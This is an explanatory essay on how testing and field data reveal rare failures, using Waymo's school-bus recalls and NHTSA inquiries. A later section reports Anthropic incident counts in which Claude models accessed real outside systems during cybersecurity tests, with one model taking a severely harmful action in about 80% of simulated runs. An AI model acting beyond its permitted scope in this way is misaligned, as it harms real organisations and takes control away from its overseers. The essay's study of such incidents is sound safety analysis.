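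Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but cars continued to pass school buses. The NTSB's preliminary account of one case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different kind of failure, an error by a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

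Even a complete set of camera images doesn't cover the case where a person gives a wrong answer. Developers would have to treat wrong answers as a condition of the whole system and test what the car does when an answer conflicts with its camera images.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. School authorities had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

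In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its operations before a fix was ready. Its software could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's notice on the flooding recall. The software could also enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's notice on the construction-zone recall. Both measures shrink the operational design domain (ODD) instead of adding tests. This is a legitimate way to close a coverage gap, as long as the system can tell when it is leaving the smaller ODD. A limit based on current rainfall, for example, would not exclude a road that is still under water an hour after the rain stops.

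### What crash rates can detect

Waymo's chief safety officer said in the statement announcing the school-bus recall that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is Waymo's own figure, but independent evidence also favours the company. In the study covered by TechSpot, its cars had about 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 203. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although differences in roads or in how crashes are counted could affect it.

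Data from large fleets can therefore answer questions about common outcomes that no test before release could. Crash rates could not reveal the school-bus fault, however, because it caused no collisions. Waymo received its 12 citations within about seven weeks, while its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. At the independent study's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, they would have had about 18 crashes, and that total could vary by about eight in either direction by chance alone. Even if the fault had caused one or two crashes, they would not have been noticeable in the overall rate.

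Waymo's field monitoring, traffic citations and media reports revealed the fault. In Austin, school buses carry cameras that record any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. Most rare failures have no such detector. For instance, doctors may not find a missed tumour until months after the scan, and even then they may not connect it to the scan.

Field data become more informative when Waymo counts encounters with a condition instead of miles. The citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, that is one citation per 120 encounters, and the true failure rate would be higher because police do not see every violation. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have 200 such encounters a week. After a software fix, 15 weeks without a violation would give 3,000 encounters, enough to put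 the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence if the encounters were independent and the software stayed the same. Waymo could make such a claim for any condition that its cars can recognise and log.

### AI agents and the choice of denominator

Deciding what to count is also a problem with AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several counts of runs in which a model acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task was to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network.

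Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four other incidents, in which a faulty configuration connected models to the internet.

| Records examined | Number | Runs with incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's runs of Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
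| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests | about 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

These rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, mainly because they measure different things. In all 43 runs, the same model had an opportunity to act outside the test. The 481 million records include many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, in which few models had such an opportunity, so their rate is little evidence of how a model behaves when it has one. The institute also counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations, whereas Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems. The 21% rate is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%.

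Anthropic identifies the missing condition as a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It had never tested such an exercise before release. It then built a simulated one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the behaviour. As with the overturned lorry, the difficulty was thinking of the condition, since testing it took very little effort.

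Anthropic's first search for incidents also had a coverage gap. It missed a set of records with internet access, and the company did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports cover only models that failed, so they cannot show how often good coverage prevents failure. Suppose 25 models fail in use, and five of them had high coverage in testing. If a fifth of all released models had high coverage, those models failed at the same rate as the rest. If half did, they failed at a quarter of the rate of the rest. Nobody publishes a register of released models with their coverage figures, so nobody can make this comparison for real systems.

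Reports also rarely include the full test record. Waymo's recall report describes the fault and the remedy in detail but does not list the scenarios the August software passed before release. Without that list, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo omitted the school-bus tests, ended them too early, or ran suitable tests that happened to pass. Each possibility would indicate a different weakness in the coverage criterion.

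Hindsight makes the missing condition look more obvious than it was. "Pedestrian with a bicycle, away from a crossing, at night" is easy to add to a test plan after Herzberg's death, but beforehand it would have been one of thousands of possible combinations, most of which would have revealed no failures. To judge a coverage method fairly, researchers would need to check how many later failures involved conditions that developers had listed before release.
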